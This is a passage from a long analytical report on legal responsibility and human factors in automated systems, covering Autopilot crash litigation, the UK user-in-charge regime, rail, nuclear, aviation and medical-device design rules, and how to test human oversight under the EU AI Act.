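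The reply is much weaker against a bystander such as Herzberg, who had accepted no terms and read no warnings. American courts also do not generally treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. Canellas and Haga add that companies sell drivers the fantasy of being a passenger while still treating them as fully liable. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury decided whether the company had broken a promise.

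### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami weighed both arguments in 2025, in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the parked vehicle.

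McGee settled separately with Benavides's family and Angulo, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The engineer Missy Cummings testified for them as an expert. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was searching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

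On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

- Tesla's share of the losses: 0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million
- Punitive damages: $200 million
- Total for Tesla: about $243 million

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said from the start that it would appeal.

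The verdict supports the modest form of the foreseeability argument. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver admitted he was not looking at the road, and it assigned him two-thirds of the fault. The punitive award is a poor guide to Tesla's part in causing the crash, since its purpose is to punish and deter. The jury did not have to explain whether it was persuaded by the research on attention, the lack of a restriction on where Autopilot worked, or Tesla's advertising. Two California juries had found for Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023. Even if the Miami verdict survives, it does not bind other juries or establish which precautions would be enough.

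The Miami jury could at least divide the fault, assigning 67 per cent to the driver. A criminal court cannot apportion guilt by percentage, and in Arizona only the driver was prosecuted.

### The user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the question of operator responsibility before any crash. Suppose the government has authorised a car to drive itself on motorways with someone in the driving seat. While the system is on, that person is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. The company responsible under the authorisation answers instead to the regulator, which can fine it. The company also commits a crime if it conceals or falsifies important safety information.

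The immunity has limits:

- **Other duties.** The user-in-charge must be fit and qualified to drive. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.
- **Requests to take over.** If the car asks her to take control, her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, whether or not she has responded. The car must give her enough time to prepare and must deal safely with a failure to respond.
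- **Compensation.** The immunity concerns criminal offences. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It need not pay the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

Under the time limit, a user-in-charge who takes over slowly could become liable for a car she does not yet control, for example if she needs 15 seconds and the system allows 10. How often that happens will depend on the time limits the government accepts and on how well cars work without a driver's help.

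The Act would have protected neither Vasquez nor McGee, because both were in cars that needed someone to watch the road. It removes the mismatch only where the car can safely drive itself, so drivers at Level 2 still face it. It helps those drivers indirectly by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

The government has planned pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and the full scheme for the second half of 2027. The immunity is untested until the full scheme is in force.

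Other countries divide responsibility differently. French rules in force since 2022 free the driver from criminal liability while an approved system is driving within its limits, and make the manufacturer criminally liable if the system is at fault for a death or injury. In Germany, the person who switches on a highly automated system remains the driver in law, and must take over when circumstances obviously require it, even if the car makes no request. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must generally compensate victims even if nobody was at fault. A German driver therefore bears more risk of prosecution than a British user-in-charge would, but an injured pedestrian in either country can claim compensation without proving that the driver was careless.

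### What excusing operators would cost

A penalty can deter an operator from taking out a phone, though it cannot restore attention that fades without her noticing. If courts excused every distracted operator because complacency is typical, the law would do less to deter someone from planning to watch a film in a Level 2 car. Prosecutors have not accepted that excuse. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people, and in 2022 prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of its kind.

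It is less clear how much such prosecutions deter. Uber threatened its operators with dismissal and dismissed nine, yet Vasquez looked at a phone for much of her shift, perhaps because nobody was likely to catch her. By contrast, drivers in the insurers' Autopilot study quickly learned to respond to attention warnings that came consistently. A small but reliable penalty, such as losing automatic steering for the rest of the journey, may change behaviour more than a rare criminal trial.

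Operators who are no longer held responsible could also lose authority. The federal rule that holds the pilot in command responsible also makes her "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. A pilot who will be held responsible for a flight has a strong reason to refuse an unsafe one, and her airline has a reason to let her. A company whose operators are not held responsible may see less need to give them the time, information or authority to stop the machine.

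Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's, but does not argue for excusing people. A machine cannot answer to society as a person can. Blaming one party does not lessen another's blame, so Arizona did not need to clear Uber of blame for its own choice when it punished Vasquez for hers.

A legislature could build on that by treating deliberate choices differently from lapses of attention. The operator would be responsible for what she did deliberately, such as watching a show, covering the cabin camera or ignoring repeated alerts. If her attention merely drifted, the company that relied on her attention would be responsible, unless it could show that it had tested its safeguards on ordinary operators and found them effective. Some cases would fall between the two. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and a habit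 like that may begin without any decision. Courts would need recordings from inside the car to judge such cases, and the company holding them may be the other defendant.

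## Laws already written from human factors research

Courts decide who was responsible after an accident, but several American regulators require a company to show, before it may use or sell certain machines, that it designed them around the people who will operate them. Their rules range from a limit on the number of colours on a screen to a single sentence about good principles.

### Thirty minutes in the loop

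*Appendix E to Part 236* of the federal rail regulations is the most detailed of these rules. It covers computer-based signalling and train control, including positive train control, which brakes a train automatically to prevent collisions and speeding. Some of its criteria are exact enough for an inspector to check with a light meter or by counting:

- The driver should have to remember no more than three "chunks" of information at once.
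- A group of displays may use at most seven colours.
- The brightness of text and background must differ by at least 35 candelas per square metre.
- A safety-critical control must need more than one action to operate it.

Other criteria require the designer to study, before designing the system, what information operators need for critical decisions, and to test any decision aid to show that it saves time or improves decisions.

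The appendix also has rules meant to keep drivers from relying too much on the automation. The system must give the driver active tasks, explain what it is doing and why, warn her before she has to act, and even out her workload. It must also require her to remain "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time.

The rulemaking record gives a reason for that last requirement but not for the choice of 30 minutes. In proposing the rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2001) wrote that a passive operator becomes less alert and less able to react, and that at least 30 minutes of sustained action would keep her involved and resistant to distraction. A small human factors task force had drafted the appendix. The agency put a document with many research references in the public file but cited no study for the 30 minutes. It repeated its explanation in the final rule of 2005.

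The source may be *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation* (Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey, 1999), a white paper the agency requested for its human factors team. It reported that people's monitoring declines significantly after about 30 minutes, citing Mackworth and Taylor (1963). The agency's explanation of the rule does not mention this finding, so the connection is a guess.

If the guess is right, the rule's drafters took a number that the research suggests as a maximum time for passive watching and used it as a minimum time for active work. A system could apparently comply by driving the train itself for five hours and then giving the driver half an hour of work. The vigilance experiments give no reason to think that this half hour would keep her alert for the next five hours.

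The rule can be read more narrowly, because the agency explained that it wanted "management by consent rather than management by exception", meaning that the computer waits for the driver's approval instead of acting unless she objects. On that reading, the computer has to keep asking for approval for at least 30 minutes, but the rule still doesn't specify what may happen after that. The rule's legal force is also uncertain. The appendix lists the requirement among several methods that designers "must consider", but words it as something the system "must" do. A manufacturer could argue that it had considered the method and chosen another.

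Sheridan and colleagues recommended an arrangement that needs no time limit. The driver would run the train by hand, and the system would warn her of a speed restriction or stop signal ahead and brake only if she exceeded the limit. Fitts and colleagues had proposed the same division in 1951, with the machine monitoring the person. This arrangement also keeps the driver in practice, which matters on a mile-long freight train, where the rear cars may take half a minute to begin releasing their brakes after her command. Harvey, one of the three authors, came from the locomotive engineers' union, which had an interest in keeping its members at the controls, but the recommendation fits the research on monitoring.

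### Recorded assumptions

The 2005 rail rule requires a railway that wants to install a new train control system to show that it will be at least as safe as the existing one. To do this, the railway estimates how long each part will run, on average, before it causes a hazardous event. The estimates must include the parts that people operate because, as the Federal Railroad Administration explained, an otherwise reliable product could make a railway much less safe if it encourages human error.

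The railway must also be able to produce a record of every assumption behind these estimates, including assumptions about human performance. The agency warned against analysis methods that assume operators never make slips or have lapses. It expects railways to compare their original assumptions with what happens in service.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Appendix F to Part 229* recommends the same practice for electronic locomotive controls, without requiring it. Designers should record assumptions about human performance in a form that is easy to compare with later experience. The appendix also repeats the 30-minute figure, but uses "should" instead of "must".

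Suppose a supplier assumes that drivers will miss one audible warning in 200. In the first year, the trains' recorders log 40,000 warnings, and drivers miss 600 of them. The supplier had predicted 200, a third of the actual number, so the railway can recalculate the risk before anyone is hurt. Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would take "immediate action" could not be checked against records in this way.

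The weakness is that each railway makes the comparison itself. The agency had asked for comments on how railways should check their estimates under real operating conditions, but it received none and left each railway to devise its own process. A company that tests its own predictions by its own method may be slow to find them wrong. There are some outside checks, since the agency must approve new train control systems and can demand a review by an independent expert. The railway must also act the first time a hazard that nobody predicted appears in service.

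There is little evidence that the rail rules have worked. In *Human Factors Considerations in the Evaluation of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control*, Wreathall, Roth and colleagues (2007) wrote guidance for railways that had to submit human factors analyses and for the officials who had to judge them. They said that people knew too little about the problems the new systems would cause, so they drew on lessons from aviation and nuclear power and interviewed railway staff. Their guidance appeared two years after the final rule, so the law required the analysis before the industry had much to base it on.

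*User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* (Cowen, Haaren and colleagues, 2026) reported that human factors still contribute to accidents on trains with automation. It also found that locomotive cab displays spread information over several units without organising it around the driver's tasks, although Appendix E calls for integrated information. These findings do not prove the rule useless, because it exempts products that were already in service in 2005, and railways often add new systems to old ones. Each product may meet the criteria separately while the cab as a whole remains confusing.

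### Control rooms after Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, an indicator light misled operators because it showed the signal sent to the relief valve, not the valve's position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in its licensing regulation, 10 CFR 50.34, by requiring the control room to show whether relief and safety valves are actually open or closed, a requirement an inspector can check by looking at the panel.

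The same regulation also requires a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The applicant must submit the design before committing to build the panels, when changes are still cheap. Feigh and Pritchett later recommended the same timing for dividing work between people and machines. Because the meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes as research advances, the requirement can cover new findings without an amendment, but someone has to decide what the state of the art is.

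The commission's staff use two guides for this. NUREG-0700 contains detailed criteria for displays, alarms and controls. NUREG-0711 covers the applicant's whole design process in twelve elements, which include lessons from earlier plants, function allocation, task analysis, staffing, training and the monitoring of operators' performance after the plant opens. Near the end of the process, crews of operators work through normal and emergency scenarios in a full simulator, and the applicant compares their performance with criteria it set in advance. The guides are not binding, so an applicant may propose other methods.

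American reactors became more reliable after these reforms, with automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor falling from several a year in the early 1980s to less than one a year by the late 1990s. But the industry improved training, emergency procedures and maintenance over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the change came from better control rooms. The full process has rarely been used on new plants. Two of the first large reactors designed under it, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service only in 2023 and 2024.

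### Flight decks and medical devices

American rules for large aircraft describe what the crew must be able to do and leave the design to the manufacturer. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, in force since 2013, the manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task for which they need the equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must help them manage the errors a designer can reasonably expect. This duty does not cover reckless or malicious acts.

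The Federal Aviation Administration's *Factors To Consider When Reviewing an Applicant's Proposed Human Factors Methods* (2001), proposed guidance that predates the rule, lists methods a manufacturer can use to support its case, including drawings, comparisons with systems already approved, engineering analyses and trials in mock-ups. The agency's test pilots and human factors specialists normally judge whether a method is good enough for the question. A drawing can show where a switch is, and a mock-up can show whether a short pilot can reach it, but neither shows whether the pilot will understand an alarm. The guidance also warns that two functions approved on different aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck.

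This approach lets the agency match the effort to the risk, and under the guidance, officials should not demand a costly evaluation of a simple change. But the strength of the evidence depends on what the agency and the manufacturer agree to for each project. There is little evidence of the rule's effect on accidents. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012, before the rule took effect, so its two crashes do not show whether the rule works.

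Medical device regulation relies most heavily on watching people use the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has particular reason to care about this because between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, and attributed many of them to design faults.

In guidance published in 2016, the FDA asks medical device manufacturers to identify critical tasks, where an error could cause serious harm, and to test the finished device under realistic conditions. The test should include at least 15 people from each group of users, such as 15 nurses and 15 patients if both will use the device, and none of them should be the manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer reports every error and near miss on a critical task, investigates the cause, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. FDA reviewers then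 assess the report, but the guidance sets no maximum number of errors.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it will appear at least once in the test is

1 − (1 − p)^15.

If a confusing button on a pump trips up one user in ten, a test with 15 users has a 79 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If it trips up one user in a hundred, the chance falls to 14 per cent. A hospital that uses the pump thousands of times a week will soon encounter the rarer problem, which the manufacturer may never have seen. Hospital reports can reveal such errors later, but they are a poor measure of whether testing reduces harm, because staff do not report every error and nobody counts how often they use each device.

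### Three forms of rule

These regulations use three forms of rule, often in combination.

| Form | Example | What the regulator checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | At most seven colours on a group of rail displays | The product | Ages, and may not suit the task |
| Required process | A task analysis before the control room is built | The company's methods and records | A company can follow every step and still produce a poor design |
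| Measured performance | Fifteen nurses using the finished pump | What people did | Holds only for the people and conditions in the test |

Prescribed designs are easy to enforce and work well when a problem has a known solution, such as a display that shows the real position of a valve. But they go out of date. Appendix E still requires designers to follow a 1988 standard for computer workstations, while Appendix F refers to a 2007 version "or more recent". The 30-minute requirement has a worse problem, because designers can't easily tell what would satisfy it.

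A required process suits new technology better, because the regulator does not need to know the right design in advance. But it depends heavily on competent reviewers, as the early rail experience suggests. Measured performance comes closest to showing whether people can do the job the law gives them, which is what the public wants to know. It is also the most expensive form, and a company can make its test too easy. A sensible rule would prescribe the few features that are known to work, require a process for the rest, and use tests with real operators to check whether the process succeeded.

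### Checklists and experiments for AI oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act states what overseers must be able to do, but not how to measure whether they can. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance.

An auditor could use a checklist to find out whether someone has told the loan officer about automation bias, whether she has had training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. A company can answer these questions in an afternoon, but it could truthfully answer yes to all of them even if its loan officers approve everything the system recommends. A longer checklist does not solve the problem, because one could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

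The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period and testers count how many bad outputs the overseers notice and correctly override. This measures what the law is meant to secure. But it requires people who know how to design such studies, and the results may not carry over from a bank to a hospital, or even to the next version of the same software. Langer and colleagues also point out that people don't always agree on what counts as an error. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs an overseer should have caught.

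They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the most worrying case, in which the checklist looks perfect but the oversight is poor. It would be better to decide whether to require an experiment by how much harm an uncaught error could do. A system that sorts job applications for a large employer would need an experiment even if its checklist were perfect, while a checklist might be enough for a system whose errors are minor and easy to reverse.

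Harmonised standards could settle much of this. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them officially. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. If a standard contained only a checklist, a provider could therefore pass by filling in the checklist itself.

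When Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the relevant standards were still in development, including a trustworthiness framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, citing delays to the standards as a main reason. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Small companies without compliance departments may instead avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires.

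### What a test would contain

A test for the bank's credit system could borrow from all of these industries. It should use the loan officers who will do the work, with their usual training and number of files per hour. A provider that tests the system before selling it should recruit similar people from outside the company, as the FDA asks of device makers. The bank would then have to repeat the test with its own staff, under its own working conditions.

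The testers would mix invented applications into the files, some with recommendations that experts had already agreed were wrong. These errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, including plausible ones, and each file should contain the evidence needed to spot the error. Where experts cannot agree on what is fair, the testers could use pairs of files that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's sex, and check whether the final decisions differ. This would detect only one kind of unfairness, but it doesn't require experts to agree on the right decision.

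Seeded errors should also be about as rare as real ones. People report more signals when they expect more of them, so a test in which a third of the recommendations were wrong would make the loan officers look more watchful than they are.

The pass mark needs both a minimum rate for errors caught and a maximum rate for correct recommendations overturned, because a bank could otherwise pass by telling its staff to reject everything. The test also needs enough seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent, or somewhat wider if a few people did most of the reviewing.

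If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 files. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 loan officers. A large bank can spare that time. A lender with two loan officers would need both of them for two weeks, so small lenders that use the same software might need to pool their results.

Testing should continue after the system goes into use, because people's habits change as they come to trust it. Airports already do something similar with luggage screeners, using software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. Sheridan and colleagues repeat a story, which they describe as alleged, that inspectors at a cola plant let fewer dirty bottles through after someone began adding cockroaches at the start of the line.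 If seeded errors do keep people alert, they would improve the bank's reviewing as well as measure it, but the bank would have to remove the fake applications before any were funded.

Before the system goes live, the bank and the provider should also write down the two rates they expect, as under the rail rules, and the level at which they will stop and investigate. They should test each new version of the software, since it may make mistakes the loan officers haven't learned to catch.

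## Whether findings about people can settle what the law should require

A bank that tests its loan officers may learn that they catch 70 per cent of the credit system's errors. The test cannot show whether 70 per cent is enough, or whether the applicants, the bank or the software company should bear the cost of the errors the officers miss.

### The missing premise

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals tend to slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The case for rewriting the rules on Level 2 cars can look like such a slide. Set out in full, it has five steps:

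1. People who supervise a reliable machine for a long time miss some of its failures.
2. Traffic rules rely on drivers to catch those failures.
3. So drivers will miss some failures, and people will get hurt.
4. The law should not accept this many injuries when an affordable precaution would prevent some of them.
5. So the law should require the precaution.

Experiments support step 1, and crash data help with step 3. Step 4 is a value judgement, and writers often leave it out because they expect readers to share it.

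Legislators who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about what the law should require. In a hypothetical country with a million Level 2 cars, crashes would kill 50 people a year if people drove these cars by hand, and 40 if they used the assistance and sometimes looked away. A cabin camera would cut that to 30 and add €100 to the price of each car. One legislator would allow cars without the camera because they are already safer than manual driving. Another would require it because, over a car's 15-year life, the cameras would prevent 150 deaths for about €670,000 each. A third points out that half of the dead are pedestrians, who gain nothing from the driver's comfort, and wants manufacturers to compensate every one of their families.

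The best reply is that the legislature has often already supplied the value premise. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight in order to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If research shows that a required form of oversight does little to protect them, a critic can object to the requirement without appealing to her own values. That is enough to support most complaints about rules that rely on inattentive drivers or hurried reviewers, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that the Act has no principles for deciding this, or for comparing a system's risks with those of the human decisions it would replace.

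### What "ought implies can" adds

According to a principle often credited to Immanuel Kant, a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. If research on attention shows that nobody can supervise a car for hours without a lapse, then nobody has a duty to do so. The conclusion is about duty, although nearly all the evidence for it is factual.

If the law should require only what people are able to do, much depends on what counts as being able. Most drivers in Trent Victor's test-track experiment avoided the object in their lane, so avoiding it was clearly possible. Suppose, though, that a driver has a 99 per cent chance of catching each hazard. She could have caught any single hazard that she missed, but her chance of catching a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The principle does little to excuse her for one miss, but it is a good reason not to write a traffic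 rule that depends on her never missing.

A driver who cannot stay attentive can still be blamed for her earlier choices. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot steer, but a court can blame her for setting out exhausted. Similarly, a driver who knows that her attention fades can switch off the assistance or stop for a break.

The principle that the law should not require what people cannot do fits punishment better than compensation. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although she could not yet meet it. It did so partly because she had insurance and the man she had injured needed compensation. When the principle does free a driver from a duty, it does not assign that duty, or the cost of the accident, to anyone else.

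### Nine reasons to require a person

Anyone who calculates how many errors a loan officer removes is assuming that she is there to remove errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a legislator might want a person to play, and only some of them concern accuracy. They specify what power the person needs for the correction, justification and accountability roles. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the purpose of each role.

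| Role | Purpose | Power the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | To change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when the machine fails | To run it or shut it down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | None over the result, but insight into it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Disputed |
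| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | To make the final decision, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the machine down | To delay it |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | None |
| Interface | Help people use the system | None |

A loan officer who catches hardly any errors fails in the corrective role, but she may still do well in the justificatory one. She can tell a refused applicant which facts counted against him, so that he can decide whether to contest the refusal. Crootof and colleagues suggest that respect for a defendant's dignity may justify keeping a human judge in criminal sentencing, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately. They see no such reason to have a person approve each shot of a missile defence system, which fires at missiles rather than people.

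Opponents of a human check can fairly suspect that some of these reasons are excuses. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily say they are needed to catch errors. If a legislator believes them, she may not consider other ways to reduce errors, such as requiring a better algorithm. Crootof and colleagues therefore want rules to state the person's role, or to make designers state it. A regulator could offer lighter oversight to a company that defends its description of the role well, and fine a company that refuses to describe it.

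Once a rule specifies what role a person should play in a decision, research can help show whether the person fulfils it. A psychologist can measure how many errors a loan officer caught, or test whether applicants who were refused a loan understood the reasons they received. The exception is the strongest argument from dignity, which holds that a decision by a person is respectful in itself, whatever its effects. No experiment could refute that argument, so a legislature has to accept or reject it on moral grounds.

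### Whether the reviewer needs real power

The loan officer can explain a refusal without being able to reverse it. But an explanation is of little use to an applicant who wants to contest the decision unless someone can act on his complaint. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, examine systems in which a person seems to decide but does not. People who deal with such a system may be confused about who is deciding and lose a real chance to object. The public also loses the chance to debate whether it wants machines to make such decisions, because a person still appears to make them.

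European guidance on automated decisions, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, requires review to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that appearances can matter for their own sake. American judges, for example, must withdraw from a case if they merely seem biased. But that rule protects actual fairness as well as its appearance, while a powerless reviewer provides only the appearance.

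Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how clean their products are. They trace some of the confusion to the word "loop". If a colleague keeps you in the loop, she gives you information and normally expects you to do nothing, but an operator in a control loop changes what the machine does. A company can therefore truthfully say that a person is "in the loop" of its lending system when she only receives reports.

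A reviewer who only explains decisions does not need a veto, as long as applicants know the reviewer lacks one and can reach someone who has it. But a reviewer who is there to protect applicants' dignity probably needs some power to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk who can only tell people that the computer will not let her do anything else, and few of those people are likely to feel respected.

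### The dispute over "complacency" and "situation awareness"

Lawyers who cite human factors research may assume that the researchers agree on its basic terms. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the field is prone to "folk models", everyday explanations that researchers treat as science. Their main example was complacency caused by automation. They made three charges against such terms:

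- They replace one label with another, instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that someone can measure.
- No observation could prove them wrong.
- People easily extend them to situations they were never meant to explain.

An investigator reasons in a circle if he says that a driver hit a stationary lorry because she was complacent, and his only evidence of complacency is the collision. The same reasoning can do real harm in court. After any accident, a prosecutor can find some fact that the operator did not know, call her ignorance a loss of situation awareness, and offer that label as proof that she was careless.

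In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also maintained that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could disprove claims about them.

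In one common test of situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation and asks the pilot, for example, where the nearest aircraft are and where they are heading. A pilot can answer correctly and then make a bad decision, or answer badly and be lucky, so her score is distinct from the outcome. If such scores never predicted performance, there would be reason to doubt the concept. The charge of circularity therefore fails when someone has measured awareness separately, but holds when an investigator infers it from the accident alone. Investigators usually have to infer it, because nobody can pause real traffic to question a driver. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) noted this limit in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* and studied whether recordings of brain activity could offer an alternative.

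A legislator can avoid most of this dispute by regulating behavior. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. A rule can specify how long a driver may look away or how many planted errors a reviewer must catch, without anyone having to decide whether the driver or reviewer was complacent. The AI Act's aim that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias does not avoid the dispute, because awareness is a state of mind.

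Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticised their field more broadly in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that it treats variation in how people work as a fault to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation, although systems depend on that variation to function. They distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. In one study of heart surgery, a new monitor did not show blood pressure in a usable form, so anaesthetic teams had to go through a long set-up before each operation. Staff came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker add that in unusual situations people are sometimes safer if they depart from the written procedure.

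If they are right, a law that punishes every departure from procedure could remove some of the adjustments that prevent accidents. But their evidence consists of examples, and hardly anyone counts the accidents that workarounds prevent. Some workarounds, such as covering a car's cabin camera, are dangerous. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They ask workers about obstacles in their jobs, including "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". A regulator could ask remote supervisors or loan officers the same question before writing a rule for them.

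### From the laboratory to the road and the office

Even a well-measured effect may not appear outside the laboratory. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without learning whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave that feedback in any condition.

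These studies may underestimate what a loan officer could learn from reviewing thousands of files over several years. Practice teaches people little, though, when the results arrive late or not at all. A radiologist can often find out later what a biopsy showed, but a loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether he would have repaid. Even after ten years, she may therefore know no more about the system's wrongful refusals than a student in a laboratory.

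Pilots also differ from drivers in that airlines select and train them, test them regularly in simulators and normally put two of them in the cockpit. Evidence that pilots fail at a task is therefore a safer guide to how drivers will do than evidence that pilots succeed. If trained pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, ordinary drivers will probably be no better at doubting their cars' warnings. But if training teaches pilots to handle an abrupt handover, that does not show that a driver who learned about her car from a salesman can handle one. Pilots' failures do not always predict drivers' failures either, because a driver can see the road directly while a pilot in cloud has only instruments. A regulator who relies on cockpit research should ask for at least one test with ordinary drivers.

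### Rules that non-specialists can enforce

A police officer at the roadside cannot calculate a driver's sensitivity to rare signals, and a judge with a full day of traffic cases cannot commission an experiment. Crootof and colleagues admit that their examples of successful regulation come from fields such as railways and nuclear power, where failures can kill and expert agencies oversee the industry closely. They accept that such expensive regulation may be harder to justify where less is at stake.

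Specialists can often do the difficult work once and give everyone else a simple number to apply. Studies of drinking and driving showed that the risk of a crash rises with the alcohol in a driver's blood, but legislators had to choose the point at which driving becomes unacceptable. Britain set a limit of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in 1967, Scotland lowered its limit to 50 in 2014, and Sweden uses 20. A police officer needs only a breath test to enforce the limit. Similarly, a UN rule requires a Level 2 car to prompt a driver who looks away for about five seconds, and the car itself measures how long the driver looks away.

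Simple rules miss some of what matters. The drivers in Victor's experiment who watched the object and still hit it would have satisfied a limit on looking away. Companies may also comply in name only. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim a human was in the loop without specifying what the person did. An inspector could easily check such a claim by dividing the hours a bank's reviewers worked by the number of files they approved. If they averaged 15 seconds per file, she would have good reason to order a proper test.

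### Removing the person

If people supervise machines badly, the law could stop requiring human supervision. Lobel wants it to go further and recognise "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. Lobel finds it odd that legislators insist most firmly on human involvement when the stakes are highest, since that is when a worse decision-maker does the most harm.

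Lobel mainly criticizes lawmakers for judging AI's faults in isolation. Lobel argues that they should compare machines with people on performance, how many people each can serve, how easily others can understand their decisions and detect their failures, how fast they improve, and how liability works. Lobel attributes the imbalance partly to bias, because people fear losing what they have, distrust whatever seems artificial and overrate their own abilities. In experiments, some patients accepted worse health care to have a human decide.

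One existing rule already works as Lobel proposes. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. This is a good precedent for banning people from a task that machines do better, but it is less useful for removing people altogether, because the pilots remain on board for everything else.

Lobel also supports the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters of the 2023 bill wanted to protect both road safety and the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel answers that job losses are a serious problem, but that retraining and welfare policy should address them and they should not influence a judgement about safety. This argument is a sound reason to keep the corrective and warm body roles apart. However, the safety evidence is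 weaker than Lobel suggests. Lobel cites a federal statistic that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. That statistic counts crashes in which a driver made the last critical mistake, and leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent and the new ones that machines would cause.

### When people and AI do better together

Research on how people and AI perform together tests Lobel's argument more directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved performance when the person was better alone and reduced it when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, did not show the overall loss, so newer systems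 might have ended it.

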